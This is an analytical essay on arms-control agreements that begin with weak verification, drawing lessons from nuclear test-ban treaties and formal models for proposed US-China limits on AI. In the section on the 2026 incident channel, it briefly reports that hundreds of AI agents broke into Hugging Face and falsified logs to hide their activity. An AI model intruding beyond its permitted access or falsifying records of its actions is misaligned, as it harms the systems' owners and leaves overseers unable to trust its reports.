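# Agreements that begin with weak verification and strengthen it later, and their use for AI

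## What a phased agreement is and where AI diplomacy stands

A phased agreement is one between states in which the limits, or the means of checking them, change in planned steps. The parties accept a rule at the outset, check compliance as well as they can, and set dates or conditions for strengthening the agreement. The first large cases concerned nuclear testing. In the 1950s and 1960s, governments wanted to end test explosions, but their scientists could not promise to detect a small one underground. Governments could wait for better instruments or sign something at once. Those that worry about artificial intelligence (AI) now face much the same choice, because the tools for checking a rule on AI are at an early stage.

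Planning for stronger verification does not guarantee it. The drafters of the 1996 test ban planned its inspections in great detail, but none have ever taken place. Monitoring of the 1963 test ban, by contrast, improved for decades although the treaty's text contains no plan for that.

### The vocabulary of checking

Diplomats use six terms here in a narrower sense than everyday speech gives them.

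| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Judging from evidence whether the parties are keeping an agreement | American officials weigh seismic records and decide whether a Soviet test broke the agreed size limit |
| Monitoring | Collecting the evidence on which that judgement rests | A seismic station in Norway records the tremor from a test in Kazakhstan |
| National technical means | A state's own satellites, seismic stations and other sensors, which it uses without entering the other side's territory | The American Vela satellites, first launched in October 1963, watched from orbit for nuclear flashes |
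| On-site inspection | A visit by the other party's or an international body's inspectors to a place the agreement covers | Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) enter Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz |
| Verification protocol | A document attached to a treaty that sets out the measurements, data and access allowed for checking it | Under the 1990 protocol to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, each side's specialists may measure large explosions at the other's test site |
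| Entry into force | The moment a treaty becomes legally binding, usually after ratification by the parties | The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, signed in 1974, became binding in December 1990 |

Verification means using monitoring data to judge whether a party has complied. Two experts can read the same seismic record and disagree about whether a nuclear test broke the limit, so better data does not always settle a dispute. A treaty's inspection rules bind the parties only once it enters into force, so even excellent rules may be unusable until then.

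### Three weak starts

Agreements begin with poor checking for different reasons, and the reason decides what it takes to improve matters later.

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, has no article on verification. Each state has to detect violations by its own means. Under a treaty like this, a state can strengthen verification without other states' consent by building better sensors, but it has no treaty right to data or access, or to monitor without interference.

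The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons (the force of 150,000 tonnes of TNT). It relied explicitly on national technical means, with each country promising to check the other with its own sensors and not to interfere with the other's. This gave monitoring a legal protection that the 1963 treaty lacks. It did not make the sensors more accurate, and seismologists need to know something about the rock around a bomb to estimate its yield from the tremor.

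The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has a long protocol that provides for a network of 337 monitoring stations and laboratories and a procedure for on-site inspection. Most of the network was unfinished when states began to sign, and inspections cannot begin until the treaty enters into force, which it still has not done. Drafters who promise a protocol, or leave one unfinished, expect verification to be weak only temporarily, but a few states can keep it weak by withholding ratification or disputing the details.

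Real treaties mix these types. The 1974 treaty relied on national means, but it also had a short protocol that required the two sides to exchange geological data upon ratification, which took sixteen years.

Four agreements supply most of the evidence on how phasing works:

- 1963, Partial Test Ban Treaty (first signed by the United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union): bans every nuclear test except those underground, with no provision for checking.
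- 1974, Threshold Test Ban Treaty (United States and Soviet Union): caps underground tests at 150 kilotons, with each side relying on its own sensors until a new protocol in 1990.
- 1996, Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (open to all states): bans all nuclear explosions, with a global monitoring network that operates although the treaty is not in force.
- 2015, Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, the Iran nuclear deal (Iran, six powers and the European Union): caps uranium enrichment, with strong IAEA inspection from the start and expiry dates on many of the limits.

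The Iran deal began with tight monitoring and set dates on which limits and some inspection rights would lapse, so it was phased largely in the opposite direction, from strong to weak.

### What there is to watch in AI

Developers create an AI model through a training run, in which a program processes enormous amounts of data and adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until its answers improve. They do this on AI chips, which are processors that perform huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Compute is the total amount of calculation, measured in FLOPs. One FLOP is a single operation, such as an addition or a multiplication.

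Ten thousand chips that each sustain 10^15 operations a second perform about 8.6 × 10^25 operations in 100 days. At a little over a kilowatt per chip, including networking and cooling, they draw more than ten megawatts throughout, roughly what ten thousand American homes use. A run of this size therefore needs a large building, a high-capacity grid connection and cooling equipment, and it leaves records of chip purchases. Satellites can photograph some of this, and customs and licensing officials can count some of the rest.

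Photographs can't show what an AI model is able to do. The finished model is a file that its owner can copy onto a few drives. Someone with access has to test it to find out what it can do, and the results depend on the questions, the tools the tester connects to it, and any further training after the main run, so two honest testers can disagree. A state that wants to know what a rival's model can do needs either the rival's cooperation or espionage.

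The test-ban negotiators were in a similar position. They worried about warheads, which sit in bunkers, and they limited explosions, which shake the ground.

Compute is still an imperfect measure of ability. Better methods get the same performance from fewer operations, and a picture of a data centre does not show whether its chips are training a model or answering customers' questions. The owner of a training run may also be in a different country from the chips. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, which China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The rule targets Chinese firms that rent American chips in third countries. Satellite images can show the data centres these firms use, but not who is renting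 the chips.

### The diplomatic position in late 2026

Nothing Washington and Beijing agreed to on AI in 2026 gives either government a way to check the other. The White House accord with six companies mentions audits, but it has no legal force and no foreign government is party to it.

The year's first attempt came in May, when US President Donald Trump met Chinese President Xi Jinping in Beijing. They discussed guardrails for AI but signed nothing, according to Stan (2026), *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*.

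AI entered the US-China trade talks in September, when US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng met in New York. China's commerce ministry afterwards described their exchange as the two countries' first dialogue on AI, held under the existing trade consultation mechanism (CCTV News, *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*). Days later Xi came to Washington for a two-day summit, which ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). Each government published its own account instead.

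Lonergan (War on the Rocks, 2026) quotes both governments' accounts. The White House announced a bilateral channel for reporting incidents and a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. According to the Chinese account, the two countries would continue their dialogue, jointly prevent misuse, and keep AI under human control. China's foreign ministry also confirmed the incident channel.

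That channel is the most concrete result of the year, and it depends entirely on each side's willingness to report incidents. Neither government has defined an incident. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether the word would cover a stolen model, an intrusion carried out with AI or a market crash, and who would staff the channel on each side. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told the American broadcaster VOA that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents, and then a shared threshold for notifying each other.

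His likely trigger is an AI agent, a program that acts on its own online, getting into another country's systems without permission. Recently, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. If agents can do this, a company may not know what to report to its own government, and that government may not know what to tell Beijing or Washington. The state that receives a notice also has no right to see the logs behind it.

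Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, argued in October that the next round of talks should settle which incidents the two sides report, how quickly, what information they share, and what happens if one of them fails to report. Setting consequences for failing to report would be the beginning of a compliance rule, but neither government has publicly adopted the idea.

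Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit, but the public record shows less agreement on AI than the headlines suggested. The main public account came from Bessent, who told CNBC the next day that both sides agree "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The White House had not yet released its own account of the meeting when CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* appeared on 20 November. In the Chinese account, as reported by Global Times, Xi said that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it always remains under human control, but he did not mention military operations in that sentence.

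The Czech site Centrum.cz, in *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, asked whether a commander satisfies the rule by approving a whole operation or whether somebody must confirm each strike. It also pointed out that neither rules nor a way of checking them had appeared. Xi and Trump's predecessor, Joe Biden, had agreed to a narrower version of the promise in November 2024, that humans would keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

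As a first limit, this is harder to check than anything in the test-ban treaties. An explosion in the atmosphere scatters radioactive debris that other countries can collect. But they can't tell from a missile's flight whether an officer or a program chose its target, because that choice is made inside a military command.

On 20 November, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), an NPR report, found no detail on what the guardrails would be or when the two governments would negotiate them. A day before the announcement, Euronews had published *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

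Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Meta and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, published in Homeland Security News Wire, judges the accord by the legal standard of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which screens foreign investment for security risks. The writer's team negotiated security agreements for the committee. Under its standard, an agreement must be effective, verifiable, and monitorable and enforceable. The accord fails because of its wording. The companies "believe" that each of them "should" put in place four layers of controls and audits, so they have no obligation that they could breach.

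The word "will" occurs once, near the end, where the companies commit to meet regularly and establish standards. The signers set no date for the standards, and nobody has a duty to follow them once they exist. An auditor would need such standards, but calling the commitment an unfinished protocol would be optimistic.

### Confidence-building or arms control

In War on the Rocks, Lonergan classes the September measures as confidence-building measures. These are voluntary, non-binding steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and lower the risk of accidental war. The model is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis. Lonergan doesn't consider the September measures arms control, because they neither restrain either country's AI work nor change the balance between the two countries, and they include no enforcement or verification.

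This description seems right, but it is less clear whether such measures can develop into agreements with checks, and the Cold War evidence is mixed. The hotline eventually led to a pair of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, agreed in 1987, and in 2013 the two governments extended the centres' work to cyber incidents. The centres also carried notices that arms treaties required, but the limits in those treaties came from separate negotiations. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 is a more encouraging case. It began with voluntary notice of large military exercises. In 1986 the participating states agreed to accept inspections on their own territory, and they kept extending the rules until 2011. But in 2023, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia announced that it would stop sharing information about its forces.

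Lonergan doubts that arms control for AI is feasible, for several reasons. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026, and the great powers show little interest in a successor. Cheating on an AI limit would be hard to detect, states would be unwilling to disclose what they have, and uncertainty about AI's military value makes any constraint look dangerous. The case for a phased agreement rests on the possibility that later verification tools could ease the problems of detection and disclosure. They would do much less to ease a government's fear of limiting itself in a race it might win. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the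 modest September results may already be close to the most the relationship allows.

On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still listed the follow-up round of the dialogue as due that month. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report, gave the date as 27 November. Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the US aimed to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). If the two sides compared how they test models, each would learn something about the other's methods but would still have to take the results on trust. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

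## Deciding whether to sign before compliance can be checked

If a government can only partly see what its rival does, it can wait for better instruments or sign at once. It can also sign a smaller limit than it would like, so that an undetected breach would do less harm.

### How much checking is enough

No monitoring system catches everything, so governments ask for a standard short of certainty, usually called effective verification, which means detecting cheating that matters in time to respond to it. In a 1985 book on the subject, written at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Allan Krass concluded from almost 40 years of arms control that no other standard could keep a verification system workable.

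He called this standard adequacy. American officials of the 1960s and 1970s spoke of "adequate" verification, and they generally believed that small changes in the balance between two huge arsenals made no difference. By 1985 the official word was "effective", which Krass linked to a doctrine that valued even a marginal lead. Seismic stations that met the older standard could therefore fall short of the newer one.

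A later, more practical checklist in The Foreign Service Journal (2009) includes three questions, only the first of which is mainly for engineers. Can a country and its allies detect cheating better than the other side can hide it? Are the checks good enough, given the other side's record and the damage a violation would do? Could the country reverse that damage in time?

In *The Politics of Verification*, the political scientist Nancy Gallagher followed the American test-ban debates from Eisenhower to Clinton and argued that how much verification is adequate is a political judgement. Early in 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete test ban, and Washington wanted seven. Mark Daley (2026), discussing Gallagher's argument in *Proving the Negative*, points out that no seismologist had worked out either number. Each government had decided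 how much doubt it could accept. They failed to agree, and the treaty they signed that summer did not cover underground tests, the ones that needed inspectors.

Gallagher treats the science as relevant. Instruments have detection limits and false-alarm rates that scientists can measure, but there is usually room to argue about what the measurements imply. For example, a country can muffle a nuclear test by setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity. Opponents of a complete ban assumed this would be easy. Supporters pointed to the difficulty of digging such a cavity and to the other traces a cheat would leave. Both sides made technical claims, but neither side's standard for adequate verification followed from those claims.

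The dispute resumed over a proposed treaty to stop the production of fissile material, the uranium and plutonium used in bombs. The Bush administration had concluded that such a treaty could not be effectively verified. According to New Paradigms Forum's *FMCT Verification*, hawks feared that the Obama administration would press its experts to reverse this finding and then call whatever half-measures it could negotiate "effective". Arms control supporters thought the Bush finding had itself been political.

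### An invented example

An example with invented numbers helps show when weak checking is good enough. Suppose the rival cheats with probability 0.2, and cheating does no damage if it is caught, because the government responds in time. A large limit is worth 10 if the rival keeps it and −40 if the rival cheats undetected. A small limit is worth 4 and −8 in the same two cases. Refusing to sign is worth 0.

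If d is the chance of detecting a cheat, the average results are:

- Large limit: 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × (1 − d) × 40 = 8d
- Small limit: 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × (1 − d) × 8 = 1.6 + 1.6d

| Chance of detection | Large limit | Small limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.6 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 2.4 |
| 0.9 | 7.2 | 3.04 |

The large limit is better than the small one only when the chance of detection is above 0.25. Even with no chance of detection, the small limit is better than refusing to sign.

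That last result holds only if the rival is fairly trustworthy. If the chance of cheating is 0.4, the government should sign nothing when the chance of detection is below 0.25, the small limit when it is between 0.25 and about 0.72, and the large limit only when it is higher.

The calculation also assumes that a caught cheat does no damage, which is generous. Edward Ifft, a former American arms negotiator, wrote for the Deep Cuts Commission that responding to violations is probably the weakest part of verification regimes, citing North Korea, Iraq and Iran. If a caught cheat still does half the damage of an unseen one, the switch from the small limit to the large one moves from 0.25 to 0.5.

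These numbers leave out deterrence, which biases them in the other direction. A rival that expects to be caught should cheat less often, so the large limit should overtake the small one at a chance of detection below 0.25. Antonia Handler Chayes, a professor of international politics and law, says verification serves to reassure the state that complies as well as to deter the would-be violator. The table also omits the value of that reassurance.

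### Why a government can't simply ask for more access

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) uses a model to explain why demanding inspectors everywhere seldom works, even though detection matters.

Two states, A and B, are in dispute, and B could arm. In each round, A either offers B a settlement or takes a costly action, such as imposing sanctions, building up its own forces or attacking. B decides whether to open itself to monitoring and whether to accept the offer. B can then try to arm in secret, at a cost k, and succeeds with probability λ. If the attempt fails, A detects it with probability τ, which is higher when B is open to monitoring.

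An arms control deal saves both sides the cost of arming and conflict. Call that saving S. B promises not to arm, and A shares the saving by making B better offers. B will keep the promise if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

where G is what B would gain by becoming newly armed, compared with being caught and punished, and δ discounts payoffs that arrive a round later. The left side is the most that B stands to lose by cheating, weighted by the chance that A learns of it, either because B's new weapons appear or because A catches the attempt. The right side is B's expected gain from cheating, less its cost.

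There is a minimum level of monitoring below which no deal holds, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. It rises when B can arm faster or when the weapons would shift the balance of power more. If A's own satellites and spies provide that much monitoring, the two can make a deal without inspectors, as the naval powers did in the 1920s. Battleships took years to build, mostly in the open, and the British Admiralty was sure it would hear of a new one.

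If A can't monitor B well enough by its own means, B has to let A in, and A then also learns things such as where B's bases are and how well B guards them. With enough access, A would do better to use this knowledge against B than to keep the deal, so B won't allow that much. This security requirement sets a maximum on monitoring, and a deal is possible only if the maximum is at least as high as the minimum. Coe and Vaynman show that without this problem, a deal would always be available however tempting it was to cheat, and the monitoring would not have to be perfect.

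By 1996 Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes, but it went on obstructing the most intrusive inspections. The Special Security Office both hid the weapons programmes and guarded Saddam Hussein, who lived in palaces large enough to conceal weapons work. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him. Senior American officials took the obstruction as proof that he had something to hide.

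The talks on intermediate-range missiles in the 1980s went better. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", then realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own factories on those terms. Negotiators settled for much narrower access, with a sensor at one plant that could show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

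Coe and Vaynman note that the arms races they study account for almost 40 per cent of all arming in the past two centuries. The problem therefore arises in the most expensive arms races, but the figure doesn't show that it alone prevented a deal in each of them. Its effect on the missile talks is hard to isolate because the Soviet leadership changed its mind about the risks of inspection while Mikhail Gorbachev was changing much else. Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement*, covers politics more fully. According to the summary by New Books Network (2026), it explains how uncertainty from domestic change, such as a new leader or social unrest, can make arms control possible.

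The model makes several simplifying assumptions. Both sides know all its numbers, including how much B would gain by cheating. Monitoring has no budget cost and never raises a false alarm, although Coe and Vaynman say a modest rate of false alarms would change little. Only B can arm in the main version, but they show in an appendix that the results hold when both sides can. The model also treats each state as a single actor, with no senate or defence ministry to persuade. Coe and Vaynman disagree with Gallagher about this domestic politics. They think domestic disputes over verification are bitter mainly because the access that would satisfy the hawks is too dangerous to grant. If they are right, a less revealing way to inspect would also ease the domestic dispute, but if Gallagher is right, opponents would find something else to doubt.

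At first sight, the model seems to discourage a government from signing early. It includes no promise of better monitoring later, so a limit that fails the transparency requirement today cannot work in the model. Coe and Vaynman also argue that a proposed freeze on strategic weapons failed in 1964 and that the similar SALT I talks succeeded after satellites had improved, which seems to favor waiting.

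But whether monitoring is good enough depends on the treaty's limit as well as on the sensors. A country with advanced nuclear skills needs closer watching under a ban on all warheads than under a cap of a hundred, because a few hidden warheads matter more when the other side has none. A government with poor monitoring can therefore reduce the monitoring it needs by seeking a looser limit.

A state deciding whether to sign should also consider whether it is counting on technical or political progress to improve verification. In SIPRI's *The politics of verification*, Krass observed that technical progress goes in one direction, because solved problems stay solved, whereas political progress can reverse almost overnight. Better satellites are therefore safer to rely on than a promise of wider access, which depends on relations staying good for years. A weak first agreement may also become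 permanent.

Daley applies the same trade-off to a rule that would require the United States and China to declare large AI training runs in advance. A monitor checking a declaration might want records of how many chips a data centre has, how they are connected and what they are running. These records would also show how fast the country can mobilise computing power, which sites do national-security work and how a leading company trains its models. Daley wants monitoring channels that separate the evidence of compliance from everything else and let the inspected state confirm what the monitor collected and kept. He says it is still conjecture that such channels can work against another government's intelligence service, and he warns that better analysis can make states more reluctant to open up.

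### Learning about the rival from small stakes

In the example, the government knew that the rival cheats with probability 0.2. Real governments have to estimate this probability, and a first agreement might improve the estimate. *Starting small and renegotiation* (Watson, 1999) studies two partners who are each unsure whether the other is "good" or "bad". A good partner cooperates for as long as the other does, and a bad one eventually betrays the other. The partners jointly set the stakes of the relationship, which can change over time, and each decides when, if ever, to betray.

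Starting small gives a bad type the chance to betray while betrayal does little harm. In his 2002 follow-up, *Starting Small and Commitment*, Watson showed that two good partners can reach lasting cooperation this way however pessimistic they are at the start. The two papers differ on how fast the bad types drop out. They drop out quickly in the best outcomes for the partners, but not when Watson requires the plan to survive renegotiation along the way.

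If the stakes rise too fast, a bad partner will wait to betray until it can gain more. Hua and Watson (2022), in *Starting small in project choice*, model this in a case where only one side's intentions are in doubt. Each round of cooperation gives both sides a payoff proportional to the stakes. Betrayal gives the betrayer a single payoff, also proportional to the stakes, and ends the relationship. Suppose, for illustration, that a payoff next round is worth 90 per cent of the same payoff now, and that betrayal gives 20 times the payoff from one round of cooperation at the same stakes. A bad partner will then betray now, rather than wait one more round, only if the stakes are due to rise by less than about 5.6 per cent.

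In laboratory experiments that Hua and Watson summarise, people who are given the choice start with low stakes and raise them, and they cooperate more when they do. But the subjects were individuals, not governments with rival ministries and elections. Arms treaties seem to follow the same pattern. The abstract of a research grant on starting small, listed by Grantome, uses them as its example because a country that carried out a huge agreement while the other cheated would face disaster.

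Watson's models assume that each partner always sees the other's betrayal, which leaves out the central difficulty of weak verification. Under a poorly monitored treaty, a rival that complies and a rival that hides its cheating well produce the same record. In the invented example used earlier, the rival has a 0.2 chance of cheating, and the government has a 0.25 chance of catching it if it does. After a first phase with no detected cheating, the government should lower its estimate that the rival is cheating only from 20 per cent to about 16 per cent. With a 0.9 chance of detection, the estimate would fall to about 2 per cent. A phase with no detected cheating is therefore a good reason to raise the stakes only if the monitoring was good. If it was weak, the larger limit should wait for better sensors.

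In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), the political scientist Andrew Kydd studied how states can earn trust through costly signals, which are steps that would hurt the state taking them if its rival exploited the opening. Such a step reassures the rival only if an untrustworthy state would be unlikely to take it. In Kydd's model, this requires trustworthy states to be more willing than untrustworthy ones to run risks for the sake of mutual cooperation. He applied the model to Gorbachev, whose concessions at the end of the Cold War persuaded many Western sceptics that Soviet aims had changed.

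Kydd assumes that each state acts rationally, knows its own intentions and can see what the other has done. Yoder and Haynes (2020), who tested his model on people in a laboratory, note that there is little empirical work on reassurance between states.

Watson's advice conflicts slightly with Kydd's. A small first limit is safe because a state gives up little by accepting it, but for the same reason, accepting it reveals little about the state's intentions. A government reassures nobody by agreeing not to do something it never planned to do. Early access would be a stronger signal, because a state that lets inspectors into one sensitive building takes a real risk, even if the limit they are checking is modest.

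### The case against signing

Critics of arms control think that agreements with weak checks mainly harm the honest party. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, says that officials in Washington hesitate to call out violations because they want to protect the negotiating process, and that they keep observing an agreement's terms, and even its spirit, long after the opponent has stopped. On this view, the harm comes from one-sided restraint, and better sensors would not fix it because the officials already know about some of the cheating.

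The other criticism is that such agreements give false assurance. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue*, written during the Cold War, attacked the habit of assuming that a country that can monitor an activity can also detect cheating, and that any cheating it misses will be too small to matter. Its main examples of serious Soviet violations were a new intercontinental missile, the SS-25, and a missile-tracking radar.

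In these examples, the United States knew about the missile and the radar, so its monitoring had worked. If the critics are right, its response failed. People who favour disarmament made a similar argument in a Carnegie Endowment publication (2010). They wrote that verification can't be perfect, and that even perfect verification would leave the problem of deterring and defeating a state that chose to break the rules. A government that doubts it would act on a violation should count detected cheating as a large loss in its own version of the invented example, and it will then find fewer large limits worth signing.

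One-sided restraint also has to be compared with having no agreement. A rival that would cheat on a limit would presumably arm without one, so the treaty adds only the harm from the honest side's restraint. That harm can be large, but the honest side partly controls it. It can choose a limit that requires it to give up little, keep the ability to resume what it stopped, and leave if the evidence points to cheating. But leaving takes a political decision, and the National Institute complains that governments put it off.

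The 150-kiloton limit on underground nuclear tests is a useful case because the United States and the Soviet Union observed it from 1976, long before its verification rules took effect. Edward Ifft recalls in *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty* that in the meantime newspapers reported charges of Soviet cheating, which scientists could not refute from the seismic data. As far as he knows, nobody has yet established whether the Soviet Union ever exceeded the limit.

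Between 1972 and 1976 the Soviet Union carried out at least 24 tests reported above 150 kilotons, three of them between 1.5 and 10 megatons, and the United States carried out at least 13. Once the 150-kiloton limit applied, the dispute was over tests near that yield. A ten-megaton explosion could be detected without a verification protocol, so the weakly verified agreement held back the largest tests but left smaller breaches in doubt.

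Even a weak agreement needs both countries to be willing to sign. Daley's proposal assumes that neither expects a temporary lead in AI to become permanent, because a government that expected this would have little reason to give its rival any warning.

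## Choosing a first limit that existing means can check

In 1963 the United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which bans nuclear tests except those underground. They had spent five years trying to negotiate a ban on all nuclear tests, and the main obstacle was how to check for small underground ones. Each country could check the narrower ban from outside the others' territory.

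Fear of fallout had led the governments to negotiate. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) counts 231 atmospheric tests by the three countries between 1953 and 1958, close to 40 a year. One of them, a 15-megaton American test in the Pacific in 1954, dropped radioactive debris on a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died. A ban on atmospheric tests would address that fear and still let the weapons laboratories test underground.

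### What the instruments could detect

In the summer of 1958, scientists from eight countries met in Geneva to work out how to detect secret nuclear tests. They agreed on four methods: recording sound waves, measuring electromagnetic waves, collecting radioactive debris and examining seismic signals (Schmalberger 1991, *In Pursuit of a Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*).

A nuclear explosion in the open air produces all four kinds of evidence. Its pressure wave travels thousands of kilometres, and the wind carries its debris across borders, where aircraft can collect it on filters. Seawater carries the sound of an underwater explosion even better. When the Soviet Union ended a three-year pause in testing on 1 September 1961, American acoustic sensors detected the explosion almost at once, and analysts could guess its size before they had any data from other sensors.

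When a test is underground, the rock traps most of this evidence and leaves only the tremor, which scientists have to distinguish from natural earthquakes. The Geneva scientists relied on a clue called first motion. An explosion pushes outward in every direction, so every station around it should first record a push. An earthquake is a slip along a fault, so some stations first record a push and others a pull. The clue fails when the event is so small or distant that its first movement is lost in the ground's constant trembling. The method was also based on the records of a single American test.

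The scientists thought that about 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric tests down to one kiloton and 90 per cent of underground tests down to five kilotons. Within months, data from a new American test series suggested that small explosions were much harder to tell from earthquakes than the scientists had assumed. That finding was partly a mistake, because the US Air Force had greatly overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes. Burr and Montford say the work was so secret that the error took several years to come out. By then the error had strengthened the American demand for inspectors.

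Project Vela, an American research programme on detecting tests, produced better figures in 1962. The Soviet Union took them as proof that inspections were unnecessary, while Kennedy's advisers still wanted inspectors to deter cheating.

### Three inspections or seven

A visit to the site might show whether a tremor came from a bomb when seismic records could not. In the early 1960s the United States usually proposed 20 inspections a year, enough to sample 20 per cent of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory, which implies about 100 such tremors a year. It lowered the number to 12 in August 1962, then to between eight and ten. On 1 April 1963 the United States and Britain proposed seven inspections and seven automatic seismic stations, according to the LBJ Presidential Library (2025). Khrushchev offered two or three inspections and three stations.

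We can roughly estimate how much the gap mattered by assuming that 100 tremors a year look suspicious, any secret tests are among them, and inspectors randomly choose which tremors to investigate.

| Inspections a year | Chance of visiting the site of a single secret test | Chance of visiting at least one of five |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 14% |
| 7 | 7% | 31% |
| 20 | 20% | 68% |

Real inspectors would have done better, because they would have gone to the most suspicious tremors first and because there were fewer tremors than Washington had believed. Even so, a cheat would have had good odds of hiding a single test from seven inspections, though the risk of getting caught would have been roughly double the risk with three.

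The two sides were closer than their public positions suggested. Kennedy had authorised his chief negotiator, William Foster, to settle for five inspections, but the Soviet side would not go above three. Khrushchev thought he had already made the concession. He claimed that an American negotiator had told a Soviet diplomat in October 1962 that Washington would accept two to four, which the American denied. He also told the British ambassador that the inspectors would be spies, and wrote in his memoirs that they would have found his country "in a relatively weak position". His suspicion had some basis, since Eisenhower had valued inspection partly as a way to get qualified observers into the Soviet Union.

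Burr and Montford doubt that agreeing on the number of inspections would have saved the full ban, because other disputes remained. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, also opposed a full ban. So on 2 July 1963 Khrushchev proposed banning tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and underwater, which needed no inspectors. He had rejected the idea in 1959, 1961 and 1962. According to the IAEA, 34 US senators had urged a partial ban in late May. Negotiations opened in Moscow on 15 July and took ten days.

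### A treaty with no article on checking

The treaty has five short articles, which the National Archives' *Test Ban Treaty (1963)* reproduces in full. They contain no verification provisions and create no body to hear complaints. In the preamble, the three governments say they are "determined to continue negotiations" towards ending all tests, but they set no date. Amendments need the consent of a majority of the parties, and each of the three original parties has a veto. A party can leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have endangered its supreme interests.

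One clause does apply to underground tests, banning any explosion that spreads radioactive debris beyond the borders of the state that carries it out. Other countries can check this with air samples, but the drafters never settled what counts as debris. The United States counted both particles and gases, while the Soviet Union counted only particles, according to the National Security Archive (2013).

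For everything else, each government relied on its own sensors. The US Air Force already ran a worldwide system that used all the Geneva methods. After 1963 the United States worked with Britain on additional stations, with proposed sites including Mauritius, Fiji, Pakistan and Australia.

Verification was least certain in space, where the system that the Geneva scientists designed could not reliably detect explosions. The United States launched the first pair of Vela satellites on 17 October 1963, a week after the treaty entered into force. They orbited more than 100,000 kilometres up and carried detectors for the X-rays, gamma rays and neutrons that a bomb gives off in space. Later models also carried light sensors to detect the double flash of an explosion in the atmosphere. Space was the only one of the three environments where the ban took effect before the instruments designed to check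 it were in place, although the satellites were already close to launch.

In September 1979 one of these satellites recorded a double flash over the ocean south of Africa. A White House panel of scientists thought it was probably not a nuclear explosion, but many intelligence analysts thought it was. Suspicion fell on Israel and South Africa, both of which had joined the treaty. The question is still open because the treaty has no procedure for investigating a suspected breach.

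The only commitment to improve monitoring was domestic. The Joint Chiefs agreed to support the treaty on four conditions, which became known as safeguards: an aggressive programme of underground tests, well-funded weapons laboratories, readiness to resume testing in the atmosphere, and better monitoring of other countries' nuclear activities. Kennedy gave the Senate similar assurances in his *Letter to Senate Leaders Restating the Administration's Views* (1963), and the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

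The generals and senators had both the right and reasons to hold Kennedy to the promise of better monitoring, though Moscow had no such right. Underground testing, which the treaty did not ban, grew partly because they also demanded more of it as a condition of ratification. Staying ready to resume atmospheric tests cost the United States between $1.6 billion and $3 billion before Congress ended the programme in 1993.

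### What happened to testing and fallout

In 1962, the last full year before the treaty, the United States carried out 96 nuclear tests and the Soviet Union 79. More than half of the American tests were already underground, but almost none of the Soviet ones were. In 1964 the United States carried out 45 tests and the Soviet Union 9, all underground. The Soviet rate roughly doubled by the end of the decade.

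The National Security Archive lists 331 American and 221 Soviet tests before the treaty's signing. It describes them all as atmospheric, but the numbers match the usual totals for tests of every kind. The United States conducted 1,030 tests in all and the Soviet Union 715, so more than two-thirds of the combined total came after the treaty.

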